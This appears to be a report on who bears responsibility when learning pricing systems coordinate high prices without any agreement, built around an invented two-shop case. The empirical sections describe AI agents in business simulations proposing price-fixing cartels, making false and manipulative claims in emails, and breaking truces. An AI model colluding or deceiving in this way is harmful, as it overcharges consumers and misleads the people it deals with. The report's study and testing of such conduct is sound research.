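# Responsibility for harm that learning systems coordinate without an agreement

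## The problem and the case used throughout

Learned coordination occurs when two or more systems learn, through training or experience, to base their behaviour on one another's, without any plan or instruction to coordinate. Pricing is the usual example. Airlines, hotels and shops have for decades used software to help set prices, and some of that software now learns what to charge. If rival sellers' programs learn to keep prices high, customers lose money even though the sellers never agreed to anything. Economists call it tacit collusion when rivals keep prices above the competitive level by watching and responding to one another, without an agreement.

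Hovenkamp, in *algorithmic price fixing*, recalls the economist Tibor Scitovsky's remark from 1941 that firms which learn from experience will sooner or later behave as if they had combined. Software can now do the learning. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, found that simple programs reached prices well above the competitive level in simulated markets without being told to collude and without communicating. *AI and collusion* (2026), a guidance post from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, includes among the ways collusion could arise that a system told to maximise profit may learn to coordinate without any human wanting it to.

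It is hard to say who should be held responsible for this harm. Competition law generally requires an agreement, and *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), a study of pricing by language models, notes that legal scholars are still asking how to assign liability when no human intended to collude. The problem also arises outside pricing. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), which looks at AI agents acting for owners, reports that when agents trigger one another's behaviour, responsibility spreads across owners, users and designers until it is unclear who is responsible.

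### Two shops and a price of 1.81

One case is enough to test most of the relevant ideas. Two shops sell the same product, and each lets a learning system set its price. Each owner's only instruction to the system is to maximise the shop's profit. After some months, both shops charge 1.81. The figures are invented for illustration.

| Quantity | Figure |
|---|---|
| Cost of one unit | 1.00 |
| Competitive price (neither shop would gain by changing its price alone) | about 1.47 |
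| Monopoly price (the shops' combined profit is highest) | about 1.92 |
| Price the systems reach | 1.81 |
| Units sold by the two shops together | 100,000 a month |
| Overcharge, at 0.34 a unit | about 34,000 a month |

The cost and the competitive and monopoly prices come from a standard pricing game that Tran and Yu (2026) use to test language-model agents in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* The 1.81 figure comes from a worked example in that paper, not a measured result, and the sales volume is invented. Not all customers in the game switch to the cheaper seller, so competition lowers the price only to 1.47, not to cost.

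The overcharge measures only the loss to people who still buy. On the game's demand curve, the two shops would sell about 16 per cent more at the competitive price, or about 16,000 more sales a month. The people who would have bought at that price also lose out, but they have no receipt as evidence of their loss.

A price of 1.81 also needs explaining, because on the same demand curve, a shop that cut its price to 1.63 while the other stayed at 1.81 would earn about 12 per cent more. If the other shop matched the cut and both stayed at 1.63, each would earn about 14 per cent less than at 1.81. The systems may have learned to respond to cuts in a way that makes cutting unprofitable, which is called enforcement, or it may be that neither has learned to try a cut at all. The prices would be the same either way, and the case leaves open which explanation is correct.

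In this report, the developer is whoever builds and trains a system, and the deployer is whoever uses it for their own ends (here, each shop). An agent is an AI system that chooses actions towards a goal. Calling a system an agent does not imply that anyone could blame it. The case has three variants.

- (a) The shops use separate systems from different developers. Each system sees the other shop's posted prices and nothing else of its rival.
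- (b) Both shops use one developer's system. Each copy works for its own shop, but the same training produced both. Assume that no confidential data passes from one shop to the other through the developer. If it did, the case would be an easier one, since the CMA already warns pricing suppliers that they can be held to account for advising rivals on the basis of each other's secrets.
- (c) The two agents can exchange messages, and they settle on a price floor. Neither owner knows about the messages or the floor.

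### Four meanings of "responsible"

Someone who asks who is responsible for the 34,000 may want to know who caused it, who is to blame, who is liable, or who ought to put it right, and these questions can have different answers.

Causing is the broadest of these ideas. Both systems caused the overcharge, and so did the owners who switched them on and the developers who trained them. That alone doesn't show that any of them is morally responsible or to blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* entry points out that a young child can cause an outcome without being morally responsible for anything, and that an adult who sets off an explosion by flipping a switch may be blameless if he or she had no reason to expect one.

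Blame is moral criticism of someone for what they did. Liability is a legal duty to pay or to suffer a penalty, and it need not rest on blame. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* explains the philosopher Joel Feinberg's account of liability without fault with the example of parents, who can be liable for what their minor children do. Remedial or forward-looking responsibility is a duty to put things right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005), it concerns what a party can be expected to do about a harm and about preventing the next one, without assigning blame. Writers disagree about whether it falls on whoever caused the harm or whoever is best placed to act.

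Suppose one owner learns in July that the price has been 1.81 since January, and could not have found out earlier. The overcharge by then is about 204,000. The owner helped to cause it, but it seems doubtful that the owner is to blame for those six months. Whether the owner must pay anything depends on local law. Still, it would be odd to say that the owner may now leave the system running as before. The owner also holds half the money from the overcharge, and so is at least a natural candidate for helping to undo the harm.

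Blame has the most demanding conditions, of which philosophers usually name two. The person must have had enough control over the action, and must have known enough about it and its consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) calls these the control condition and the epistemic condition. Both rest on a general requirement of moral capacity, which is the ability to respond to moral reasons. Most adults have this ability, but on the usual view animals and very young children do not.

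In the pricing case, different parties meet different conditions. An owner has moral capacity and a good deal of control, since the owner can cap the price or turn the system off, but probably lacks knowledge. Anyone can see the price of 1.81 on the shelf, but not the 1.47, or that the rival's system is helping to hold the price up. An owner who has read the CMA's warning has less of an excuse for not knowing than the person at the switch. A developer knows more about how such systems learn, but in variant (a) may know nothing about the rival's system. The systems are closest to the harm, since they choose the prices and react to each other's, but their moral capacity is the condition most in doubt.

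### An argument that nobody is jointly responsible

The following argument shows that the parties taken together cannot be held responsible for the overcharge, even if no one party did enough to answer for it alone.

1. Parties are jointly responsible for a harm only if they acted together.
2. Acting together needs a shared intention.
3. A shared intention needs an agreement or something like one.
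4. These systems, and their owners, have none.

So nobody is jointly responsible for the overcharge.

The argument is valid, because its premises form a chain of necessary conditions and the last condition is not met. Each premise also has some common sense behind it. For example, two strangers who happen to park badly on the same morning, and between them block an ambulance, have not done anything as a pair. The conclusion rules out only joint responsibility, and leaves open whether an owner or a developer is individually responsible for some part of the harm. Refuting a premise would remove this reason for denying joint responsibility, but it would not show that anyone is jointly responsible.

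Much of the dispute over premise 1 is about what "responsible" means. If it means "liable", the premise is false as stated. Navies sometimes cancel shore leave for a whole crew because of what several sailors did, and some clans accept collective punishment for one member's wrong. People may think these arrangements unfair, but they exist, and nobody who defends them supposes that the whole crew or clan took part. A duty to repair harm does not require joint action either. The premise is much more plausible if "responsible" means "blameworthy", but that version is disputed from both sides. Individualists such as Jan Narveson hold that only individual people can bear moral responsibility in the full sense, so even a group that did act together is not to blame as a group. Virginia Held, by contrast, has argued that a mere collection of people can be to blame for failing to act together. In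 her example, three passers-by find a man trapped in a collapsed building and bleeding from the leg, cannot agree on what to do, and do nothing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds the verdict puzzling, because whatever blame there is seems to divide among the three with none left over for the group. If that reply is right, Held's example does not refute premise 1. The premise would still need defending against harms that are harder to divide, and the overcharge may be one, since the price at either shop depends on what the other charges.

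The classic support for premise 2 is John Searle's case, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* retells. People scattered about a park run to a central shelter when it starts to rain. On another day, the same people make the same movements as part of an outdoor dance performance. Only the dancers are acting together, and since the movements match, Searle attributes the difference to what they intend. Most philosophers who work on the subject agree that acting together requires a shared intention, meaning the state of mind, or set of linked states, that makes several people's actions one thing they do together.

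*How to be minimalist about shared agency* (Salomone-Sehr 2023) argues that people act together when their activities conform to a common plan and the plan helps to explain why they all conform. Nobody needs to have designed the plan. Passengers leaving a packed subway car bump into each other, slow down, and end up moving at one speed that it would be awkward for any of them to break. Two pricing systems that have reached a price of 1.81 by trial and error, and would lose by leaving it, seem similar to the passengers. But the theory covers only behavior that is intentional under some description, which is why it excludes honeybees. Whether it applies to pricing software therefore depends on whether the software sets prices intentionally, and the subway example doesn't help to answer that.

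People may also act jointly without anyone intending the joint action under any description. For example, many people pursuing their own projects may together ruin a local environment through pollution. Some philosophers say the polluters did this jointly. Others see only many separate acts whose effects add up to harm, and would presumably see the two shops the same way.

Premise 3 holds only if an agreement is necessary for a shared intention. Margaret Gilbert, in *Shared intention and personal intentions*, finds it intuitive that an appropriate agreement between the parties is sufficient. Her wider theory comes close to making it necessary as well, since it bases acting together on a joint commitment. Such a commitment arises only when all the parties have openly expressed their readiness, and it gives each a claim on the others to do their part. Michael Bratman's theory requires less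 in this respect. Its conditions are that each person intends that they act together, that each intends to do so because of both their intentions and through plans that fit together, and that all of this is out in the open between them. Bratman grants that mutual obligations usually accompany such intentions, but denies that they are essential. Two human shopkeepers who had never exchanged a word might meet Bratman's conditions if each intended that they keep the price high together and both knew this. They would not obviously meet Gilbert's, unless posting a price can count as expressing readiness.

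The remaining premise, premise 4, is the only one about AI. *Acting with AI* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, directly supports half of it by arguing that current systems do not form "we" intentions, have no normative commitments, and cannot take part in genuine common knowledge. Even without that argument, the premise seems secure in variant (a), because the systems exchange only prices. It is harder to defend in variant (c), where two agents have sent each other messages about a price floor and then kept to it. If an agreement is an exchange of assurances about what each party will do, it is not clear what is missing. Someone who thinks that only a being with commitments can give an assurance will answer that the messages merely resemble assurances.

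The part about the owners is a separate matter. In variant (c) neither owner knew of the floor. If a human sales manager had fixed it with a rival, the owner's ignorance would hardly settle the matter, but whether an AI agent's dealings count as its owner's in the same way is open to argument. In variant (b) there are no messages. If each owner chose the common system knowing that the other had it too, a critic might call that something like an agreement. If neither knew, the critic can point only to the developer, who dealt with both shops but promised neither of them anything about the other's price.

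## What learning systems do when they coordinate

The price of 1.81 could come from two systems that respond to each other's price cuts, or from two that never try a cut. According to *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026), the idea that pricing programs might learn to collude emerged around 2015. Most of the evidence since then comes from simulated markets.

### How two learners can reach a high price

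The early experiments mostly used Q-learning, a method in which a program keeps a table of what each choice is worth in each situation. In the pricing case, the situation is the pair of prices that the two shops charged last period, and the choices are the prices on a fixed list. The program posts a price, records its profit and corrects one entry in the table. With the settings that Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, take over from earlier work, the correction is:

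new entry = 0.85 × old entry + 0.15 × (this period's profit + 0.95 × the best entry for the next situation)

At first the program picks prices mostly at random, then gradually shifts to whichever price has the highest entry. Suppose both programs are charging 1.81 and one happens to post 1.63. Its shop earns about 12 per cent more for one period. If the other program then drops to 1.63 while the first goes back to 1.81, the first shop earns about 30 per cent less than usual in the next period. The entry for the cut reflects both the gain and the loss, because it includes the value of the situation that the cut leads to. After enough repetitions, that entry falls below the entry for 1.81, and the program stops cutting. The other program's table must also come to rank a low price above a high one as a reply to a cut, but neither table contains anything like a promise or a threat.

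In 2020, Calvano and colleagues found that a price cut in their simulations set off a limited phase of punishment, after which prices gradually climbed back. The result held when the firms' costs or demand differed and when the number of firms changed. When Tran and Yu ran similar programs, prices settled about 73 per cent of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level, or at roughly 1.80 in the pricing case. Their programs needed three million periods to learn, which would take more than 300 years for a shop that changed its price every hour. Most of the learning would therefore have to happen in simulation before the shop switched the system on.

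People can produce the same pattern without talking. UNSW BusinessThink's *How petrol retailers coordinate prices to increase profits* describes petrol retailers in Melbourne who coordinated only through the prices on a shared data platform, whereas Australian petrol cartels in the 1990s had needed 40 to 45 phone calls. When a smaller retailer's delay grew too long, the dominant retailer let prices collapse, and once sold below wholesale cost for four weeks.

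Two learners can also reach a high price without reacting to each other. Suppose both systems happen to test 1.60 one week and 1.80 the next, and neither accounts for the rival's price. On the game's demand curve, each shop's sales fall by only 10 per cent and its profit rises by 20 per cent, so both systems will estimate that customers hardly mind the higher price. If one shop had made the change alone, its sales would have fallen by 40 per cent and its profit by 20 per cent. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) studies errors of this general kind, in which sellers choose the best price according to a wrong model of demand. In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay describe how all the firms may also charge more, without the punishments that collusion traditionally needs, if one firm's software can change prices faster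 than its rivals' can.

Researchers still dispute which of these explanations fits the Q-learning results. Some later studies that Tran and Yu cite trace the high prices to quirks of the learning process. *Who Leads and Who Collects* points to evidence that prices end up competitive or not depending on whether the program also learns from the profits it would have made at other prices.

Customers pay 1.81 in every case, but the owners' incentives differ. If nobody enforces the price, each owner could raise profit by cutting it to 1.63, and an owner who understood this would want to correct the system. If the rival's system enforces the price, a cut will reduce the owner's profit, so self-interest will not bring the price down.

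### The forced-deviation test

Tran and Yu test for enforcement directly. They copy a running simulated market, including the agents and their histories, and force one agent in the copy to cut its price for one period. Both markets then continue with the same random draws, so any difference between them comes from the cut. If the agent's price is cut from 1.81 to 1.63, and the rival then posts 1.81 in the original and 1.63 in the copy, the rival has matched the full cut and its response is 1.

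Even a shop that cares only about this period's profit lowers its price somewhat when its rival does, by 0.29 to 0.44 of the rival's cut in this game, so a response above zero is not enough to show enforcement. Tran and Yu therefore require a larger response and check that the rival's cut is unprofitable. Q-learning programs pass easily. They lower their prices by about 1.3 times the cut, and the agent that made the cut loses money. A language model explicitly instructed to punish cuts responded with 1.72 times the cut, which gives some assurance that the test also detects punishment in language models.

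The main experiments used small language models, mostly one with 0.6 billion parameters. Tran and Yu trained them by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat choices that earned more profit. They varied the rival that the model faced in training, then paired each trained model with a copy of itself.

| Rival in training | Price when two copies meet | Profit, as a multiple of competitive profit | Response to a 10% cut | Does the cut pay? |
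|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the model | 1.50 | 1.05 | 0.00 | No |
| A rival that matches the model's last price | 2.00 | 1.50 | 0.00 | Yes |
| A rival that cheats (first run) | 2.00 | 1.49 | 1.00 | No |

Training the model against copies of itself produced a fixed rule of charging cost plus 0.50. When Tran and Yu multiplied all the money amounts by ten, which raised the competitive markup to 4.73, the model still added 0.50. At the original scale, the rule happens to set a price near the competitive one, so cutting the price is unprofitable even though no competitor responds. In a simulated asset market, the same kind of training produced another fixed rule, which earned as much as a cartel would. The model followed the same rule when it traded alone, so the cartel-sized profits did not depend on the other trader.

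The price-matching rival charged whatever the model had charged one period earlier, so the model learned to keep its price high. But this rival never cut its price first, so the model did not learn how to respond when a rival did. When two copies of the model competed, either could have earned more by cutting its price by 10 per cent. Tran and Yu got this result in all three runs and call such agents "deterred".

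The cheating rival charged the monopoly price but undercut it by 10 to 25 per cent in about half of all periods. The model learned to match these cuts, which was immediately profitable because the rival raised its price again right away. Two copies of the resulting model charged 2.00, as the deterred models did, and earned almost the same profit. But in four of nine runs, a 10 per cent cut now lost money because the other copy matched it. In three runs, the copies kept prices high even though a cut would still have earned more, and in the remaining two they undercut each other until prices collapsed.

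Enforcement here was a by-product of training to exploit a cheat, and it was weak. Two of the four successes were narrow, and in the pair that Tran and Yu examined most closely, price cuts of up to 5 per cent were profitable even though the other copy matched them. With only nine runs, the true rate of enforcement could be between 14 and 79 per cent. Still, the result shows that enforcement cannot be inferred from prices and profits, since both looked the same in the deterred and the enforcing pairs.

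A price war would have stopped the cheating rival, and in training it would have earned more than matching did. The models did not learn to wage one because they tried it only 5 to 23 times per run, in about 40,000 replies to a cheat. Tran and Yu then replaced one reply in ten with a price war and trained the model as if it had chosen the war. The main model learned to wage price wars in all four runs, though in three of them it did so mostly in situations like those where the war had been forced. What a model learns therefore depends a good deal on what goes into its training, which the developer decides.

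Language models can also set prices from a prompt alone, with no training in the market. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) summarises the first experiments, by Fish and colleagues, which tested whether such agents reach high prices without instructions to collude. Part of their evidence that agents punished price cuts was that a firm's price tended to follow its rival's previous price. Tran and Yu reproduced that correlation with an agent whose instructions covered only the current period's profit, so it had no reason to punish a rival. Of the prompted pricing models they tested, only GPT-5.2 clearly responded to price cuts as an enforcer would, by matching them in full, but it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. They did not test other developers' leading models or agents equipped with tools, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest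 systems now in use.

### Petrol stations in Germany

German petrol stations must disclose their prices, and pricing software became widely available to them in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) found that stations which adopted the software raised their margins, but only where they had local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted it. In a short 2023 article with the same main title, two of the co-authors, Clark and Ershov, put the average rise at about 15 per cent. Where every station in a small market had adopted, margins rose by almost 40 per cent relative to markets where none had. An earlier version of the analysis, a 2020 working paper by Assad, found the same pattern but smaller rises of 9 per cent overall and 28 per cent for pairs of adopters.

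The researchers had no list of which stations used the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how a station priced, such as how often it changed its price and how fast it reacted to competitors. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of four such measures changed within four weeks. Stations that buy the software may differ from those that do not, so the researchers estimated the software's effect from how widely each station's brand had adopted it.

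Where all stations had adopted the software, they became more likely to answer a competitor's price cut with an immediate cut, as they would if they were enforcing higher prices. This evidence is not fully independent, because reaction speed was one of the signs used to identify adopters. But the stations became no quicker to follow price rises, and a general increase in speed would not explain why they reacted faster only to cuts. Clark and Ershov know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by the stations or the software firms. They also could not observe whether neighbouring stations used the same software, so the study does not show whether the German markets resemble variant (a), with separate systems, or variant (b), with a common one.

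### Agents that make proposals in words

Something close to variant (c), in which a price floor is settled by message, has happened in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by Andon Labs. In it, several language-model agents run competing vending machines at one location for a simulated year. Futurism reported in February 2026 that an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a price-fixing cartel there.

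*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,583 emails between agents from 20 runs of the simulation. In one email, the Claude Opus 4.6 agent, writing as "Charlie Downs", told a rival that several operators had been discussing how to keep margins healthy. It suggested charging $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water, and asked whether the rival would align its prices. The agents had instructions to run a profitable business, and the researchers found nothing in those instructions that encouraged or prohibited collusion.

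Such emails were a minority. Li and colleagues used another language model to sort the emails, and it labelled 12.6 per cent as misaligned, a category that covers threats, manipulation and false claims as well as proposals to coordinate retail prices. False claims made up most of the category. The odds of an agent sending back a misaligned email were 1.65 times as high if it had received one, but that figure covers the whole category, not just price proposals.

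Later models differ in how readily they collude. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model still joined price cartels, but less than its predecessors had. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes a return to collusion. Claude Fable 5 was the only one of three models to initiate price collusion in the Arena, and it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations.

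These agents often broke their word. Reece (2026) quotes an account of a July run in which GPT-5.6 Sol, buying drinks at $1.50, persuaded its competitors to sell for no less than $2.15 and then charged $2.14. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 broke 11 truces across its runs. At one point the model recognised that price fixing could violate American antitrust law, but it later moved towards similar schemes.

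Proposals in words and enforcement through prices therefore need separate evidence. Tran and Yu let language-model traders send each other one message per period. Of one model's messages, 79 to 84 per cent proposed acting together, but none contained a threat, and no trader responded when another deviated. The Q-learning programs enforce high prices without exchanging messages. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes language-model firms that divided up several markets, also without messages. In variant (c), the logs might show an exchange that looks like an agreement even if neither system would respond to a breach. If both shops then kept to the floor for months, the messages alone would not explain why.

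### Whether the systems depend on each other

The Q-learning programs and the language models that learned to match price cuts both count as cases of learned coordination, because each system's behaviour has come to depend on its rival's. Models with a fixed markup do not count, because they would charge the same price whatever their rival did.

Deterred models are harder to classify. They learned to keep prices high from the way a scripted rival responded in training, but the shop across the road has no influence on the price they charge. If the 1.81 price arose this way, there would be less reason to treat the overcharge as a single harm that the two shops produced together. Each system would have charged 1.81 whatever the other shop did, so one could assess each shop's responsibility separately.

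Dependence can also run in only one direction. Tran and Yu paired a deterred model with an enforcing one, and their test identified the enforcer. One shop's system could therefore be monitoring and responding to the other's without the other responding to it. Even when the dependence is mutual, whether the systems are acting together depends on what joint action requires.

### What makes high prices more likely

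Keppo and colleagues varied the number of sellers and how much the sellers had in common. Most of the agents ran on the same openly available language model, and each agent's prompt specified how much weight to give future profits. Patient agents gave them a lot of weight, and short-sighted agents gave them none. Each row below averages ten runs, and the last column compares the price with the two-seller competitive price of 1.47.

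| Sellers | Price | Rise above 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents, same model | 1.80 | 22% |
| Two patient agents, larger and smaller model | 1.78 | 21% |
| One patient agent, one short-sighted | 1.62 | 10% |
| Two patient agents, one without the rival's past prices | 1.58 | 7% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learning program still learning | 1.58 | 8% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learning program with learning switched off | 1.51 | 2% |
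| Three patient agents | 2.00 | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 1.63 | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 1.51 | 3% |

Two short-sighted agents settled at the competitive price. When a language model was paired with a Q-learning program, their prices did not stabilize within 1,000 periods. The Q-learning programs had trained only against each other, and they did not respond when the language model held its price steady to encourage cooperation. Pairing two related models of different sizes barely changed the final price, but the pair took more than twice as long to reach it.

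The figures for larger groups need an adjustment because they all use the competitive price for two sellers, and the competitive price falls as sellers enter. On the same demand curve, it is about 1.37 with three sellers and 1.31 with five. Five agents still charged about 15 per cent above the competitive price for five sellers. Prices did fall sharply after the third seller, but the results do not show that five sellers are enough to restore competition.

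Keppo and colleagues measured prices but did not force any price cuts, so their results do not show how much of the rise the systems enforced. They argue that prices are the right measure because prices are what harm consumers. That is reasonable for deciding when consumers need protection, but less helpful for deciding whether two systems acted jointly.

Shops control several of the conditions that raised prices, including whether they use the same system as their rival and how far ahead it looks. They can also tell the system not to collude, and the CMA advises businesses that set prices with language models to consider such instructions. When Keppo and colleagues tested this with GPT-5-mini, two patient agents charged 57 per cent above the competitive price without the instruction and 29 per cent below it with the instruction, which was only just above cost. A shop would be unlikely to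 want prices that low, and Keppo and colleagues doubt that firms have an incentive to give the instruction or that authorities could verify it. The GPT-5-mini results also weaken the case for relying on differences between agents, because prices were still 36 per cent above the competitive level with one patient and one short-sighted agent.

### Testing before deployment

Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities could test pricing programs in simulated markets before firms use them, and flag any program that responds to a rival's price cuts in a way that keeps prices high. The forced-deviation test is one way to do this, but it requires a market that the tester can copy. A developer can build such a market, while a regulator studying a live one cannot. Tran and Yu suggest that the regulator use a replica or compare similar markets, though these methods are less precise.

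The result also depends on the rival. In variant (b) the developer has both systems and can test the pairing that customers will face, but in variant (a) neither developer has the other's system, and a model that passes a test against a copy of itself may behave differently against another model. A test of one-period price cuts can miss a system that punishes only repeated or very large cuts. Some of Tran and Yu's models answered a 20 per cent cut with a price war in the third period but only matched it in the fifty-first.

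The deployer's settings can also make a developer's test results unreliable. When Tran and Yu added the line "Reference price: 1.34" to the prompt, twelve of nineteen trained models abandoned the price they had learned and held 1.34 instead. A developer who tested the model without that line would have learned little about the price the shop's customers would pay.

Researchers need to force a price cut to see whether agents retaliate, because what the agents write doesn't reliably predict what they do. Openly available models mentioned price wars or retaliation in up to 16 per cent of their responses but never acted on it. The test takes fairly little computation, since it needs about as many calls to the model as running the original market.

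## Acting together without an agreement

Two systems can respond to each other's prices without acting together, just as people on a crowded pavement adjust to one another while most of them walk separately. Bratman (2022), in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, takes the pavement example from Gilbert and uses it to distinguish acting together from strategic interaction, in which each person acts only on expectations about what the others will do. Two systems that enforce a price of 1.81 at first look like the people on the pavement. According to premises 2 and 3, they lack a shared intention and the agreement, or something like one, that would underlie it.

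### Bratman's five building blocks

Bratman starts from the plans of a single person. Someone who plans to visit a sister in Boston next month has a reason to buy a ticket and a reason not to book Paris for the same week, but can decide later how to get from the airport to the house. Such plans are partial. A rational planner fills them in as time passes, keeps them consistent, and does not reopen them without new information. Bratman's proposal is that a shared intention can consist of ordinary plans like these, if they have the right content and the right links to each other. Suppose two people share an intention to travel to Boston together. On his account:

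1. Each intends that the two of them travel to Boston together. "Together" here means only that both make the trip, for instance on the same plane.
2. Each intends that they do so partly by way of the other's intention. This interlocking rules out a traveller who means to get the other to Boston in the boot of a car.
3. Each intends that they travel by way of sub-plans that mesh, and by responding to each other in ways that keep the joint trip on course.
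4. Each person's intention will persist if the other's does, and only if it does, other things being equal.
5. All of this is largely in the open, so that each can know it of the other.

The persistence condition can hold because the trip would be no fun alone, because each person needs the other's help to board the plane, or because they have exchanged promises. Only promises involve anything like an agreement, and Bratman says they are not essential. He gives the example of a string quartet whose members have all been reading Ayn Rand, the novelist who championed self-interest, and who insist that they owe each other nothing. They can still play the quartet together, because each intends that they play it and keeps in time with the others for that reason. A player who knowingly spoils the performance is irrational, given what he or she intends, but showing that the player has wronged anyone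 takes a further moral argument. If Bratman is right, premise 3 is false.

Bratman's account is much less helpful against premise 2, since it explains acting together through shared intention. Its conditions are also only sufficient. He allows that other psychological mechanisms could serve the same function, so a pair that doesn't meet his conditions may still be acting together. The conditions are also less demanding than they look, because nobody has to have all five thoughts in mind. People may consciously think only that "we" are doing this and hold the rest as dispositions, such as a tendency to be annoyed with oneself for getting in the other's way.

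### The conditions applied to the two shops

The table treats keeping the price at 1.81 as the possible joint activity and the two systems as the possible parties to it.

| Condition | (a) Separate systems | (b) One developer's system | (c) Messages and a price floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each intends that both keep the price high | No sign of it | No sign of it | The messages express it |
| The intentions interlock | No: each system sees only a price | No: being alike is not enough | The messages refer to the other's part |
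| Sub-plans mesh, with responsiveness | In behaviour, if the systems enforce | In behaviour, if the systems enforce | Only if the messages guide the prices |
| Each intention depends on the other's persisting | In behaviour, at most | In behaviour, at most | Doubtful, since such agents often break their word |
| All this is in the open | Prices are, aims are not | Prices are, aims are not | Between the systems, but not to the owners |

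In variants (a) and (b), the first difficulty is finding an intention that both shops keep the price high. Each owner asked only for profit at their own shop. The values in a Q-learning program's table record only its own shop's profit, and the rival's price appears in the table as part of the situation, as the season might.

The intentions do not interlock either, because neither system has access to what lies behind the other's price. Roth (2004), in *Shared Agency and Contralateral Commitments*, sets a stricter condition, that people who act together must be able to act directly on one another's intentions, much as they act on their own. In variant (b), the two copies may well have the same dispositions, but two strangers who went to the same school can also have the same dispositions without acting together. Each copy may also have no information that its rival is a copy.

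Variant (c) differs because a message proposing that both shops charge at least a certain price has the right content, which a table of profits lacks. But the message may not affect the prices that follow. A tester could copy the market, delete the messages from the agents' histories in the copy, and see whether prices still stayed at or above the proposed minimum. If they did, the messages would be poor evidence of any intention behind the agents' prices.

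### Enforcement without the intention

Enforcement comes closest to meeting the responsiveness and persistence conditions. A system that cuts its price when its rival does, and raises it again when its rival does, behaves as if it were willing to charge 1.81 for exactly as long as the rival was. But Tran and Yu count a response as enforcement whatever rule produces it, so a system that copies its rival's last price can enforce a high one even though its rule contains nothing about a joint price.

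*Acting with AI* describes a similar gap between behaviour and content when people use AI agents. An agent that adjusts to feedback, breaks the user's goal into steps and keeps track of a long conversation mimics responsiveness, meshing sub-plans and persistence. The result is a "functional illusion" of shared activity, and the paper uses Bratman's conditions to find where the user's belief in a shared plan differs from what the agent is doing. In the pricing case, neither owner believes in a shared plan, so only an outsider looking at the price charts might have this illusion.

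Bratman also requires that the parties' responses track the joint activity, and a recent experiment bears on whether learned responses do. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning programs in the same pricing game, switched the learning off, and forced one program in each pair to change its price for one period. After a price cut, the rival lowered its price in 1,013 pairs, and in 1,006 both programs then returned to their earlier pattern of prices. Earlier researchers had read this response as punishment. But when one program was forced to raise its price to the monopoly level, the rival still lowered its price in 960 pairs, from an average of about 1.78 to about 1.51, before returning.

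A partner in a joint effort to keep prices high would be unlikely to respond to a price increase with a price war. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso grant that a punishment rule could in principle react to any departure from the set price, including an upward one, but they found a simpler explanation. In 914 of the pairs, the two programs' tables lead back to the same pattern of prices from every possible starting point, so prices would return to that pattern after any disturbance.

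The programs do not meet the persistence condition either. When the researchers matched programs from different training runs, the average price fell from about 1.78 to about 1.53. Calvano and colleagues had seen a similar drop in 2020 with programs that were still learning, although prices partly recovered as the programs adapted to their new rivals. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that training had produced "a property only the pair has". In one sense that makes the high price more of a joint product, since neither program can produce it with just any partner. But the programs did not hold a high price for as long as their partner did. When they met a scripted opponent that started at the high price and would punish any cut for ever, they undercut it and incurred the punishment.

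These findings also qualify the claim that Q-learning programs make price cuts unprofitable. The usual one-period cut lost money in 92 per cent of pairs, but the programs had not found the best available departure, which, by exact calculation, would have raised the deviating program's profit by 17.5 per cent on average. Language models may behave differently. For example, one that had learned to copy its rival's last price would follow a rise as readily as a cut, and so would track a high joint price somewhat better than these programs did.

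### Gilbert on commitment and the right to complain

Gilbert thinks that accounts like Bratman's omit an entitlement to rebuke one another, which people who do things together take for granted. In *Walking Together* (Gilbert 1990), Sue Jones is out walking alone when Jack Smith starts to walk about a foot away from her. Suppose each wants to go on walking beside the other, and each knows this because they have told each other so. Gilbert argues that they are still not walking together, because Sue would not be entitled to rebuke Jack if he drew ahead. To give her that entitlement, Jack need only ask whether he may join her, and Sue need only say that she would like the company.

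*A Simple Theory of Acting Together* (Gilbert, 2022) holds that people act together if and only if each acts in the light of their joint commitment to endorse a goal "as a body", which means roughly that their actions combine to imitate those of a single person with that goal. Once all of them have openly expressed their readiness for the commitment, none can cancel it alone. If José is walking to the bank with Marta and announces that he is going home, she may well feel that he should have got her agreement first. The obligations are not moral ones, so people who do wrong together owe each other their parts in Gilbert's sense, even if morality forbids each of them to go through with it. People could therefore be jointly committed to a price floor even if it were illegal.

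Gilbert means her conditions to be necessary as well as sufficient, so if she is right, there is no joint action where they are not met. This is the best support for premise 3. But even Gilbert does not require an actual agreement. In *Shared intention and personal intentions*, someone tells Jake and Kirsten to go to London together, and they exchange pleased glances and start working out the details. Gilbert says they share an intention even though they never made an agreement. Premise 3 is consistent with her view only because it adds "or something like one".

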